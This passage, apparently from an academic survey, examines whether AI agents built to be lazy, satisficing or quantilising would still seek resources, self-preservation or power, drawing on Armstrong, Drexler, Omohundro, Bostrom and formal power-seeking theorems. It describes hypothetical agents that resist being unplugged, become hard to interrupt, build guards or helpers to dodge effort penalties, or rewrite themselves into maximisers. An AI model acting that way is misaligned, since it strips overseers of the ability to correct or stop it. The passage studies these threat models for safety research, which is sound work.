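Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a very capable system would stay lazy, writing in *Can we just make it lazy?* (If Anyone Builds It) that "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium". They argue that a lazy AI would not mind building an energetic one, and might even "cure" its own laziness if it found a way that took little enough effort.

They imagine a huge international effort to train AI to be lazy, using practice problems that penalise it for doing too much or persisting too long. They don't expect companies to try this, since lazy AI is less profitable. They predict that the training would produce a "surface patch", and that the laziness would not last if the system were trained further until it could cure cancer. Their main reason is that a planning system built to "Push on reality in the following direction" is simpler and more stable than one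 built to push a little, but not too much, and not to build anything else that pushes harder.

The model above gives a reason to doubt part of this. Suppose the agent could delete its dislike of effort, and expects that it would then put 500 units of effort into the goal worth 1,000. Under its present utility function, that future is worth about 1,000 − 500 = 500, while keeping the dislike is worth 990 − 46 = 944. So the agent should keep it, if it counts its modified self's effort as its own. This reason doesn't apply to an agent that is merely indifferent to extra effort, or to one that counts only the effort of its present program.

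The argument from simplicity has a similar weakness, because the term −cx is fairly simple. The argument is more plausible if x has to cover helpers, successors and everything else the agent sets in motion, since that definition is complicated.

The model assumes that the agent has a stable dislike of effort, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training can create one. Their prediction may be right, but they support it with a recurring lesson of past research and cite no experiment.

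### Goals that an agent can finish

Another way to make an agent stop is to give it a goal that it can finish. Simon's satisficing seems to offer this, because the agent accepts the first option that meets a set standard. A woman selling a car might take the first offer of at least $5,000 without wondering whether the next caller would pay more. If nobody offers that much for a month, she might lower her standard.

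A maximiser, an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility, may keep checking its work even when its goal is limited, like Bostrom's paperclip maker in the first section. Suppose its goal is to make exactly ten items, with a utility of 1,000 for success and 0 for anything else. It has made ten and is 99% sure of the count. If each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the first adds 9 units of expected utility, the second 0.9 and the third 0.09. If the agent dislikes effort for its own sake and loses 1 unit of utility per recount, it stops after one recount. If it loses only 0.1 units per recount, it stops after two.

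*Task goal* illustrates the same problem with the enchanted broomstick from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broomstick has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock, and a full cauldron is worth 1 however much water it holds. The broomstick can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

*Mild optimization* generalises the problem. If using slightly more energy can always make a plan slightly more likely to succeed, a maximiser will use all the energy it can get, even if its only goal is to paint one car pink.

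*Task goal* suggests limiting the required probability as well as the result. The broomstick would then accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron to at least 90%. Once it has carried out such a plan, it has no reason to do more. However, flooding the workshop also meets this standard. The car seller takes the first good offer, so her choice depends on the order in which offers arrive. A rule that only defines which plans are acceptable doesn't determine whether the broomstick uses a single bucket or floods the workshop.

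### Why permission to stop is not enough

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent under such a rule could easily turn into a maximiser. If U is the utility function and E denotes expected value, then in general

E(U if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U if a satisficer of U exists)

because the maximiser always makes the choice that is best for U and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if the satisficer has an acceptable but complicated plan, it could turn itself into a maximiser and leave the plan to its new self. For a program that can rewrite itself, this might be the easier way.

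BruceyB, a commenter, supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she refuses the 9. She would accept the 9, so she expects only 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the 10 and expect exactly 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximiser.

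Other commenters pointed out that Sally could commit beforehand to refusing the 9. Armstrong took this as further support, since a satisficer that chooses whole strategies would often act like a maximiser without rewriting itself. That is true of Sally, who has only one acceptable strategy, but a satisficer of this kind with several acceptable strategies can still pick a modest one.

The title of Armstrong's post is stronger than his argument supports. A satisficer whose present plan is good enough gains nothing from becoming a maximiser. Armstrong replies that becoming one would also meet its standard, so it might do that instead. *Mild optimization* describes satisficing more carefully, as reflectively consistent (the agent approves of its own way of deciding) but not reflectively stable (it approves of other ways too). The agent could also become a maximiser gradually, because at many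 points in a program, taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one.

Removing the push to optimise is therefore not enough. A safe agent would have to rank the modest plan above every extreme one, including building a helper that carries on after the agent has stopped. An intrinsic dislike of effort would favour the modest plan, but the designer has to make sure the agent counts effort correctly.

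One commenter proposed moving the limit into the utility function, so that the agent counts paperclips up to nine and ignores any beyond that. An agent that wants an expected nine paperclips would be satisfied with a one in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected yield is ten. The agent with the limit in its utility function would reject that gamble and make nine paperclips. But as Armstrong points out, this agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and that kind of agent keeps recounting its paperclips.

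### Tasks with limited time and resources

The broomstick's task limits the result but not what it may use to achieve it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that practical tasks usually limit both. He accepts that many goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources, but only if they are indefinite in scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and more intelligence would not widen that goal. Drexler writes that pursuing long-term subgoals for such a task would bring no net benefit and "would waste resources". Developers can therefore train systems not to act on, or even plan for, anything outside the task.

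Drexler also reports a counterexample from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. An agent that wants only to play the best possible game of chess could still benefit from turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery, because its goal, though limited to chess, sets no limit on quality, time or equipment. A deadline discourages gathering resources only when gathering them takes longer than the agent has. If the agent must move within a minute, it can't use a computer that takes a day to build, but it can use a rented one that is available in five seconds. A more capable agent might gather resources faster, so limits on equipment and spending matter more for it.

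In his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described AI systems as doing what somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Many tasks fit this description, but people can also set tasks without such limits. In his report, he imagines a system with access to the internet and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts, and notes that it could profit from a bet on falling prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. In the later *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he grants that systems which persistently pursue unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving themselves. But he disputes that AI must have such goals, since developers train models to perform tasks, not to survive.

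Drexler and Armstrong disagree less than they seem to, because Armstrong asks what an agent might do when its standard permits extreme plans, while Drexler asks whether ordinary development would produce an agent that considers such plans. Drexler's answer depends on developers successfully training the limits into the agent and on users continuing to set limited tasks.

### Designs for agents that do less

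Under the dormancy reward described in the first section, an agent receives reward only while its goal is complete and it is passive, so needless activity reduces its total. Suppose the maker of ten items is 99% sure of its count and has 1,000 time steps left, each worth a reward of up to 1. If it rests at once, it expects 990. If it uses one step to recount and raises the probability to 99.9%, it expects 0.999 × 999 ≈ 998, so it recounts. A second recount would slightly lower the expected total, so it then rests. With a million steps left, and each recount cutting the chance of error tenfold, it would recount four times before resting.

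A reward that continues also gives the agent something to protect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will undo the work as soon as the agent rests, and that spending ten steps building a guard would cut this to 1%. Resting at once has an expected reward of 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, while building the guard first has an expected reward of 0.99 × 990 ≈ 980, so the agent builds the guard and then rests while the guard works. A new instruction would also interrupt the reward, which gives the agent a reason to be hard to reach. To prevent this, the designer would have to count the guard's activity as the agent's own and reward the agent in a way that didn't depend on its being left alone.

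Garcia proposes penalising the energy an agent uses to act and plan. A limit on energy would rule out plans that need a lot of power, and people may also find simple plans easier to understand and respond to. Garcia does not claim that the proposal comes close to making AI safe. A penalty on the agent's own energy leaves out energy that other machines use on its behalf, so the agent can still delegate work with little penalty. It might even lead the agent to work hard now to use less energy later.

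In *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, Kinniment (2022) considers a more ambitious version, in which the agent's utility depends heavily on the physical parts of the world that do its thinking. Such an agent might behave in ways that an agent outside its environment could not, and she suggests a suitable utility function might keep its behaviour mild. She describes her specific arguments as rough and exploratory.

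*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* replaces the minimum standard with an exact target. In the simplest case, the agent makes the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. This deals with one of Armstrong's problems, because becoming a maximiser would overshoot a target such as a 95% chance of a full cauldron. But an exact expected value doesn't guarantee moderate actions. An agent with a target of ten paperclips could toss a coin and make either none or twenty, and an agent with the 95% target could run an extreme plan 95% of the time and otherwise do nothing. The designer still needs a way to choose among the plans that hit the target.

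Jessica Taylor's quantiliser limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. To illustrate the problem it addresses, *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a maximiser that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether this causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as the actions a person might take. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) defines a q-quantiliser as an agent that ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top proportion q.

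Suppose the base distribution contains a million equally likely trading plans, and the most profitable one crashes the market. A maximiser picks that plan. A person choosing at random would pick it one time in a million. With q at 0.01, the quantiliser chooses at random among the best 10,000 plans, so it picks that one one time in 10,000. No plan becomes more than 1/q = 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 100 times as large. If plans to build a harder-working machine are rare in the base distribution, the quantiliser will choose them fairly rarely. *Mild optimization* considers this the key advance over satisficing, since a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser as readily as it would carry out any other plan that was good enough.

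The same limit makes quantilisers unsuited to tasks that require very rare plans. If only one plan in a billion would cure a disease, the quantiliser will find it at most one time in ten million. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution being safe. Carey argues that people may forget to mention some possible failures when they specify a reward, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

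Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Garrett Baker, another commenter on Henage's post, imagines an AI whose every action has a 0.1% chance of being the next of ten steps towards a bomb. It would finish the bomb after about 10,000 actions on average. Similarly, if an agent quantilises ten separate decisions with q at 0.01, a particular sequence of actions can become 100^10 times as likely as it was before quantilising, which makes the bound useless. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends the method to whole sequences of decisions and gives an algorithm showing that this is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimisation. *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something engineers could readily build.

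A quantiliser doesn't try to minimise effort, either. If the people whose behaviour forms its base distribution mostly work hard, trade often and buy more equipment when they can, it will too.

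## Why an efficient agent may still seek more resources

An agent can keep gathering resources without enjoying hard work. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems able to improve themselves would have four natural drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His later paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) defines a drive as a tendency that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it.

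Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It has a reason to acquire computers to run its algorithms and money to buy chess books and lessons. Omohundro thinks this could lead it to break into computers and rob banks. The robot also has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it would then win no more games, and nothing in its utility function counts against killing them.

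The same robot would try to waste nothing, because it can use a minute of computing saved on one game for the next. Finding a better search algorithm takes some work once and helps in every later game, so the robot should look for one early. It should also acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and nobody else can take them first. Omohundro lists efficiency and resource acquisition together, and both follow from the goal of winning more games.

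### The resource balance principle

Under Omohundro's resource balance principle, such an agent would divide its resources so that one more unit would add the same expected utility wherever the agent put it. If a unit would add more in one place than in another, the agent gains by moving some there. Omohundro applies the principle to computing time, sense organs, memories and even the terms in an agent's language.

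To illustrate, suppose the chess robot has 100 units of hardware to divide between search, which examines possible moves, and memory, which stores past positions. Using s units for search is worth 6√s to it, and using m units for memory is worth 8√m. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. One more unit of search adds about 3/√s, and one more unit of memory adds about 4/√m. With 50 units each, these come to 0.42 and 0.57, so the robot should move some hardware from search to memory. It should stop when

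3/√s = 4/√m

which happens at 36 units of search and 64 of memory. The total value is then 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100, compared with 99 for the even split. The robot leaves nothing idle, because even the last unit adds about 0.5.

The same proportions are best for any number of units. With R units, the best total value is

6√(0.36R) + 8√(0.64R) = 10√R

and one more unit adds about 5/√R. If the robot can buy or sell hardware at a price of p per unit, measured in utility, it should trade until 5/√R equals p. The best number of units is therefore (5/p)².

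| Price per unit | Units the robot ends up with | Search | Memory | Total value after buying or selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 9 | 16 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 144 | 256 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 900 | 1,600 | 260 |
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 3,600 | 6,400 | 505 |

At a price of 0.5, the robot keeps what it has. At a price of 1, it sells 75 units, and an observer might think it wanted little. At 0.1, it buys 2,400 more. Its goal and way of deciding are the same in each case, so the same equation can lead it to economise or to acquire more, depending on the price.

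The downside of each unit has to include everything the robot gives up to get it, such as money and time, and the risk that people catch it stealing and switch it off. An intrinsic dislike of using hardware would add to this downside. If the total downside were zero, the robot would always want more, because √R keeps growing as R increases.

Becoming more efficient can give the robot reason to acquire more hardware. Suppose a better algorithm doubles the value of any amount of search, to 12√s. The best total value rises to about 14.4√R, and at a price of 0.5 per unit the robot now does best with 208 units instead of 100. This depends on the task. If the robot only had to store a fixed list of positions, better compression would reduce the memory it needed.

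### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends the argument to a wide range of final goals and situations. He expects many intelligent agents to pursue survival, the preservation of their present final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have good instrumental reasons to do something without feeling one, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

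Bostrom expects resources to become radically easier to acquire as technology matures. An agent that can build a self-copying spacecraft could gradually colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one, provided nobody else lives there. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if the extra resources brought little benefit. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to calculate better ways of running the planet, and to defend it.

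Heavy discounting of the future made the lazy agent in the previous section less likely to build a helper, but it would not necessarily end this expansion. Bostrom points out that an agent considering a probe launch set for 100 million years from now would discount the resources the launch used as well as those it brought in.

Bostrom also describes agents that would not expand. An agent that can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful may find that getting more isn't worth any effort. An agent that starts late may find that its competitors have already taken everything within reach. He adds that strategic considerations among powerful rivals could qualify his thesis in ways that nobody fully understands.

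### Does a rational agent need a goal?

Omohundro's robot has a goal because he gave it one. Some writers have tried to show that any sufficiently capable AI would, like the robot, maximise expected utility. They argue that an agent that doesn't do so will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, and that a capable agent would avoid this.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that this attempt fails. The mathematical result behind it requires an agent's preferences to satisfy four axioms, and nobody has found a sure-loss argument for one of them, continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires it to give up B for a gamble between A and C if the chance of C is small enough. An agent that refuses to risk C at any odds violates continuity. It might pay a penny to avoid even a one in a trillion chance of C, but the penny buys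 a little safety, so the agent has not accepted a certain loss.

This exception could matter for the chess robot, because a robot that refused any plan with even a tiny chance of killing someone would turn down many ways of gathering resources that a maximiser would accept. Bales thinks other versions of the argument may do better, but suggests that asking what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop will sometimes be more useful than refining the formal model.

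Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, which applies even if every capable AI does maximise expected utility. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. The first step holds because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, whatever an agent has done, there could be a utility function that rates that exact history above every other. A robot that only twitches could be a perfect maximiser in this sense and have no use for extra resources such as money.

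Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may discourage behaviour that they permit. Suppose an agent pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. It might simply like going round in circles. But if it wants money for anything else, it has a reason to stop, and training that scores agents on the money they have left would favour agents that don't trade this way.

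Shah's objection therefore doesn't refute Omohundro's conclusion for agents that care how the world turns out. It shows that rationality alone doesn't make an agent care about this, though training might, since developers usually want results.

A forum post, *Against Instrumental Convergence*, doubts that training an agent for results would make it seek more resources. It argues that if we searched at random for a program able to run a paperclip factory, we would most likely find one that ran it just well enough to pass our test. When that program had nothing left to do, it might shut down or sit in an empty loop. In the comments, the author applies this argument to AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. If a random change during training had made AlphaZero try to obtain more computing power, the change would not have helped it win simulated games, so training would probably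 have discarded it.

Other commenters replied that developers don't choose programs at random, and that any agent that plans towards an imagined future could recognise that more power gives it more futures to choose from. The author answered that a chess program can plan towards winning while considering only chess moves, so it will never think of drugging its opponent. One commenter expected even this program to show instrumental convergence within chess, by repeatedly taking steps that are useful in many different plans, such as winning pieces.

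Omohundro's robot, unlike the chess program, can make plans that involve money, tutors and the person standing by the plug. The AlphaZero example is good evidence about a system whose training offered no resources to acquire, but it is much less reassuring about a system trained on tasks where extra money or computing power helps it succeed.

### More resources than what?

Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions Bostrom's assumption that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would promote almost any goal. An action seems to promote a goal if it makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison, and doing nothing doesn't always work as one. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job only by doing nothing, because any attempt to follow up on the application will lead to rejection. Doing nothing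 clearly helps Artie, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

Sharadin solves this by comparing one action with another. Almost any agent would do better by acquiring extreme resources than by acquiring none, but this is dangerous only if those are the agent's only two options. He gives the example of a man called Brett, who is more likely to get whatever he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That shouldn't worry Brett's neighbours unless he is likely to face that choice.

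Sharadin denies that extreme resources are generally better than moderate ones, which is the comparison that matters for safety. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and the million would be worse for someone who wants to be middle-class. He reaches the same conclusion on another account of promoting a goal, which defines it as making the world fit the goal more closely. If an agent wants to count all the sand on a beach, each grain it counts brings the world closer to that goal, but owning more machines does not in itself.

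The gum example is less clear-cut for a maximiser. A million dollars could pay the shopkeeper to stay open late, which would make the purchase very slightly more likely. A maximiser would therefore take the money if it were free, just as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps checking its paperclips.

Sharadin has a better answer for goals that are never complete, such as calculating the digits of pi. He grants that extreme resources may be more useful for such a goal than moderate ones, but points out that trying to get them is harder and could fail in more damaging ways. For example, an agent that tries to take over a power station might lose the computer it already has.

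In the chess robot's case, this difficulty and danger are part of the price and could well keep it above 0.5, in which case the robot would buy nothing. Sharadin is right that we can't start from an arbitrary goal and conclude that an agent will seek extreme resources. But his distinction between having resources and pursuing them is less reassuring as an agent becomes more capable, because the agent can then acquire them with less difficulty and danger. He also thinks that any reasons to seek extreme resources are probably weak and that stronger reasons could outweigh them, but even a weak reason is enough if the agent has no reason to do anything else.

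An agent's other goals could give it stronger reasons to limit the resources it takes. *Against Instrumental Convergence* suggests that people don't pursue money without limit because money is only a small part of what they care about. Omohundro expects the drives he describes to do harm only if designers leave social concerns out of the utility function. Suppose the chess robot loses 0.1 for each unit of hardware it acquires, and another 0.3 because it cares about the people it takes the unit from. It then takes 56 extra units instead of 2,400. If the second loss is 0.4 or more, it takes none.

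But a second goal leads an agent to acquire less only if acquiring things makes that goal harder to achieve. Suppose the robot doesn't care about other people but wants to win at Go as well as chess, and hardware is equally useful for both games. At a price of 0.1, it would want 5,000 units instead of 2,500.

### Saving now to spend later

The chess robot uses its hardware immediately. Another agent might do better to wait, and for a long time it would look like an agent with very modest goals.

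Physics provides an extreme example. According to Landauer's limit, erasing one bit of information uses at least

E = kT ln 2

joules of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of the background radiation that fills space today, it is a hundredth of that. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, notes that computers can get round the limit by using reversible operations, but that correcting errors still has a cost. Resetting the memory that holds the errors means erasing bits.

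Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argue that a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible might gather resources and then sleep until the universe is colder, because erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. They call this aestivation, after the sleep of some animals through the hot months, and offer it as a possible reason why we see no aliens. The cosmic background radiation is cooling as the universe expands, and should reach a final temperature of about 2.7 × 10^−30 kelvin in around 1.4 trillion years. Each joule would then be enough to erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can now. In principle, the mass of the Earth could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

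A dormant civilisation would eventually have a reason to start computing, because the universe has a final temperature. If cooling went on forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the civilisation would never compute anything. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that it might make sense to start long before the final temperature is reached, after about 270 billion years, because below about 10^−8 kelvin further cooling does little to reduce errors. The civilisation should also use energy slowly once it starts, since computing quickly would warm it up. Where its own heat sets its temperature, using energy at one ten-thousandth of the rate gives it ten times as much computation in total.

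A gain of 10^30 from waiting 1.4 trillion years averages about one part in 20 billion per year, so a civilisation that discounted the future any faster would do better to use its energy immediately. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a mature civilisation would face few risks and have little reason to discount. It might also pause its own thinking, so that the wait seemed to take no time.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is currently no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Erasing a bit means moving its disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that the entropy had to go into the background radiation, whose temperature determines how much energy erasure takes. But the universe is full of objects that are still at different temperatures. A civilisation can run an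 engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the engine to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold object. One bit of order erases one bit of error at any temperature, so the civilisation loses nothing by doing this now, as long as it controls both objects.

They agree that waiting would pay once the civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach and brought it to a single temperature. Its only remaining source of work would then be the difference between its store, at temperature T_R, and the background, at temperature T. The number of bits it could erase is

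N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

where C is the store's heat capacity. If the store is at 300 kelvin and the background is at 100, the expression in the second pair of brackets comes to about 0.9. If the civilisation waits until the background has fallen to 1 kelvin, it comes to about 293, so waiting gives it about 325 times as many erasures. If it had used the difference at once, its store would have cooled to 100 kelvin, and it would gain almost nothing by using each later small fall in temperature as it came.

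Even then, Bennett and colleagues find that the civilisation could put off waiting by walling off some of the cold background radiation and treating it as another object under its control, for as long as it had matter to build walls with. The cooling of the universe therefore gives the civilisation another reason to take control of as much matter as possible, even matter with no useful energy left. They caution that a more realistic model of the universe might change the case for waiting.

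They disagree with Sandberg and colleagues about when to spend resources, but in both accounts the civilisation has reason to gather them first. A sleeping civilisation would be inactive because waiting serves its goal, like the warehouse robot that saved its battery for tomorrow's delivery. If the civilisation found an unlimited supply of easily obtained energy today, it would wake up and start computing.

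A sleeping civilisation also could not safely ignore its surroundings. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it can hold its territory against other civilisations, and they warn that staying at home is risky because more expansive ones may be around. It might also want to prevent losses of matter. About 2.5% of the matter that goes into new stars now ends up in black holes, and the civilisation could reduce this loss by adding dust to gas clouds so that they broke up into smaller stars.

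The more an agent can gain by saving its resources for later, the more it would lose if a rival took them first. Suppose its store of resources yields 1,000 units of utility if it spends everything today and 100,000 if it waits. A 1% chance that a rival will take the store in the meantime lowers the expected utility of waiting by 1,000, as much as the agent would get by spending everything today. The agent would give up as much as 1% of its store to remove that risk, by building defences or by dealing with the rival first.

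## What the theorems on power-seeking prove once action has a cost

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in ordinary prose that agents with very different goals would gather resources. Several researchers have since tried to prove something similar. A proof must state exactly what the agent can do, what it wants and what its actions use up, so we can check where that use enters the proof and how changing it affects the result.

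### Taking resources from places the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a universe made up of separate regions. At each time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the regions:

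U(s) = Σ U_i(s_i)

Here s_i is the final state of region i. The agent follows a plan that makes this total as high as possible.

Such an agent might take resources even from a region that doesn't affect its utility. It could do so if the region offers what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan that replaces all the resources it uses and produces extra. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. By Theorem 1, if the agent has enough spare resources for a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to, at least one of its best plans takes resources from that region, though another equally good plan might leave the region alone. By Theorem 2, if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, all of its best plans take them. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about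 the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing the region.

They illustrate this with a universe of bits. Burning a bit ruins it and gives the agent one unit of energy, which it can use to flip another bit between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent has two zeros at home, each worth 1 to it once flipped, and a neighbouring region holds three ones that are worth nothing to it. It burns two of them to flip both zeros and leaves the third, because it has nothing left to flip. If each neighbouring bit is worth 0.4 to the agent, it still burns two, giving up 0.8 to gain 2. If each is worth 1.5, it leaves them alone and burns one of its own zeros to flip the other.

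Action in this model has an opportunity cost, because energy used on one bit is not available for another, but it has no intrinsic cost. Suppose we add an intrinsic cost of 0.6 for each bit the agent burns or flips. Gaining one unit of utility takes two operations, which cost 1.2, so the agent does nothing. At 0.4 per operation, the total is 0.8, and the agent burns its neighbour's bits again. Theorem 3 can also allow for a dislike of acting, if taking resources leaves a trace in the region and the agent dislikes that trace. The agent still takes the resources if the gain is larger than the dislike.

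The model also assumes that working in one place never delays the agent's work in another, because the agent chooses an action in every region at every step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the suggestion that powerful machines would leave people alone because resources are so abundant. They argue that more energy in space is no reason to leave the Earth's, since the agent could take both. Each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it stores about 10^8 more. Their argument works for an agent that can act everywhere at once. An agent with only ten machines would send them to the ten best sites, and it might not send any to the Earth until it had built more machines.

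The agent also finds the best plan without using any time or energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no realistic agent could do this, and that their model is therefore unsuited to predicting when an agent with limited computation would start to seek power.

### Shuffling the rewards

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about what most goals would favour, instead of what follows from one particular goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates their model in a simplified form. An agent moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below 1. The power of a state s is

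Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent would get starting from s if it acted as well as possible. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The expectation E averages over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues work out what "most" reward functions favour by shuffling a set of rewards among the states. For example, an agent can switch itself off for good or enter a room with two states, either of which it can stay in. The rewards 3, 2 and 0 can be assigned to the three states in six ways. The off state gets the 3 in two of these. In the other four, a state in the room gets the 3, so the agent does better to enter.

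The first theorem generalises this. If the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, then the first state has more power under at least as many shuffles as the second does. By the second theorem, moving towards the state with more options is also optimal under at least as many shuffles as moving towards the other, provided that the agent can't reach either set of futures any other way. Since an agent that has switched itself off has only one future, staying on is optimal under most shuffles.

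This model assigns rewards to states, so the only penalty for moving is delay. In the example, if each step in the room subtracts 1.5 from the agent's reward, the agent enters only when the off state has the reward of 0. That happens in two of the six cases, so switching off is now optimal in most shuffles.

A one-time cost has much less influence on a patient agent. Suppose that the best state in the room gives 1 more per step than the off state, and that entering has a cost of 50. At γ = 0.99, the extra rewards add up to 99, so the agent enters. At γ = 0.9, they add up to 9, so it doesn't. But if staying in the room has a cost of 1.5 per step, entering isn't worthwhile at any γ. A patient agent might therefore work very hard to reach a good position even if it dislikes effort, as long as keeping the position takes little work.

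The theorems don't cover an agent that is known to dislike effort. Even if we added states in which the agent has just exerted itself, shuffling the rewards across all states would reward effort as often as penalise it. To represent the dislike, we would have to keep the penalty for effort fixed and shuffle only the other rewards.

### Agents with random goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a more general model, in which the agent follows a path through a decision tree. At some points the agent chooses the branch, at others chance determines it, and each path ends in an outcome. Any strategy gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

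The agent's utility function is random, subject to three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to have a given utility, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes. These conditions represent our ignorance about what the agent wants. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems would have random goals.

His Proposition 1 concerns an agent choosing between two positions, one of which offers every lottery available in the other and at least one more. The agent is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries, but it may not, because the extra lotteries may be useless to it. For example, someone who wants tea gains nothing from a menu that adds coffee, and may pick either menu.

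Under Proposition 2, the agent chooses the larger range with probability 1 if that range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent can give any one of them a probability of 50%, with 25% for each of the others. A better machine would let it give its favourite 60% and the others 20% each. If the utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, the machine raises the agent's expected utility from 0.625 to 0.7. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes gains something from the machine.

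The gain may be tiny, though. If the utilities are 1, 0.99 and 0.99, it is only 0.001. If using the machine has an intrinsic cost of 0.01, the first agent uses it and the second doesn't, so the probability is no longer 1. Tarsney points out that an agent will accept a small enough cost or risk for this kind of power. How small depends on the agent's goal.

Tarsney applies both propositions to survival. A dead agent can only do nothing, so only one lottery is available to it. A surviving agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has other options as well. Survival is therefore a convergent instrumental goal in at least the sense of Proposition 1. He calls this argument slightly idealised, and one thing it leaves out is the work of staying alive. An agent that has to keep finding fuel will run out if it does nothing, and if it dislikes finding fuel, it can't get the dead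 agent's lottery while staying alive. Even where the argument holds, an agent that protects its ability to act may still choose to do nothing.

According to Proposition 5, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what random agents will choose. Suppose an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one of three outcomes, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can give any one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. If the agent finds two outcomes perfect and one worthless, the first position is worth 1 and the second 4/5, so it prefers to rule out the bad outcome. If it finds only one outcome worth having, the first position is worth 1/2 and the second 3/5, so it prefers to make the good outcome more likely. We can't say which position most agents would prefer unless we know which sort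 of agent is more common.

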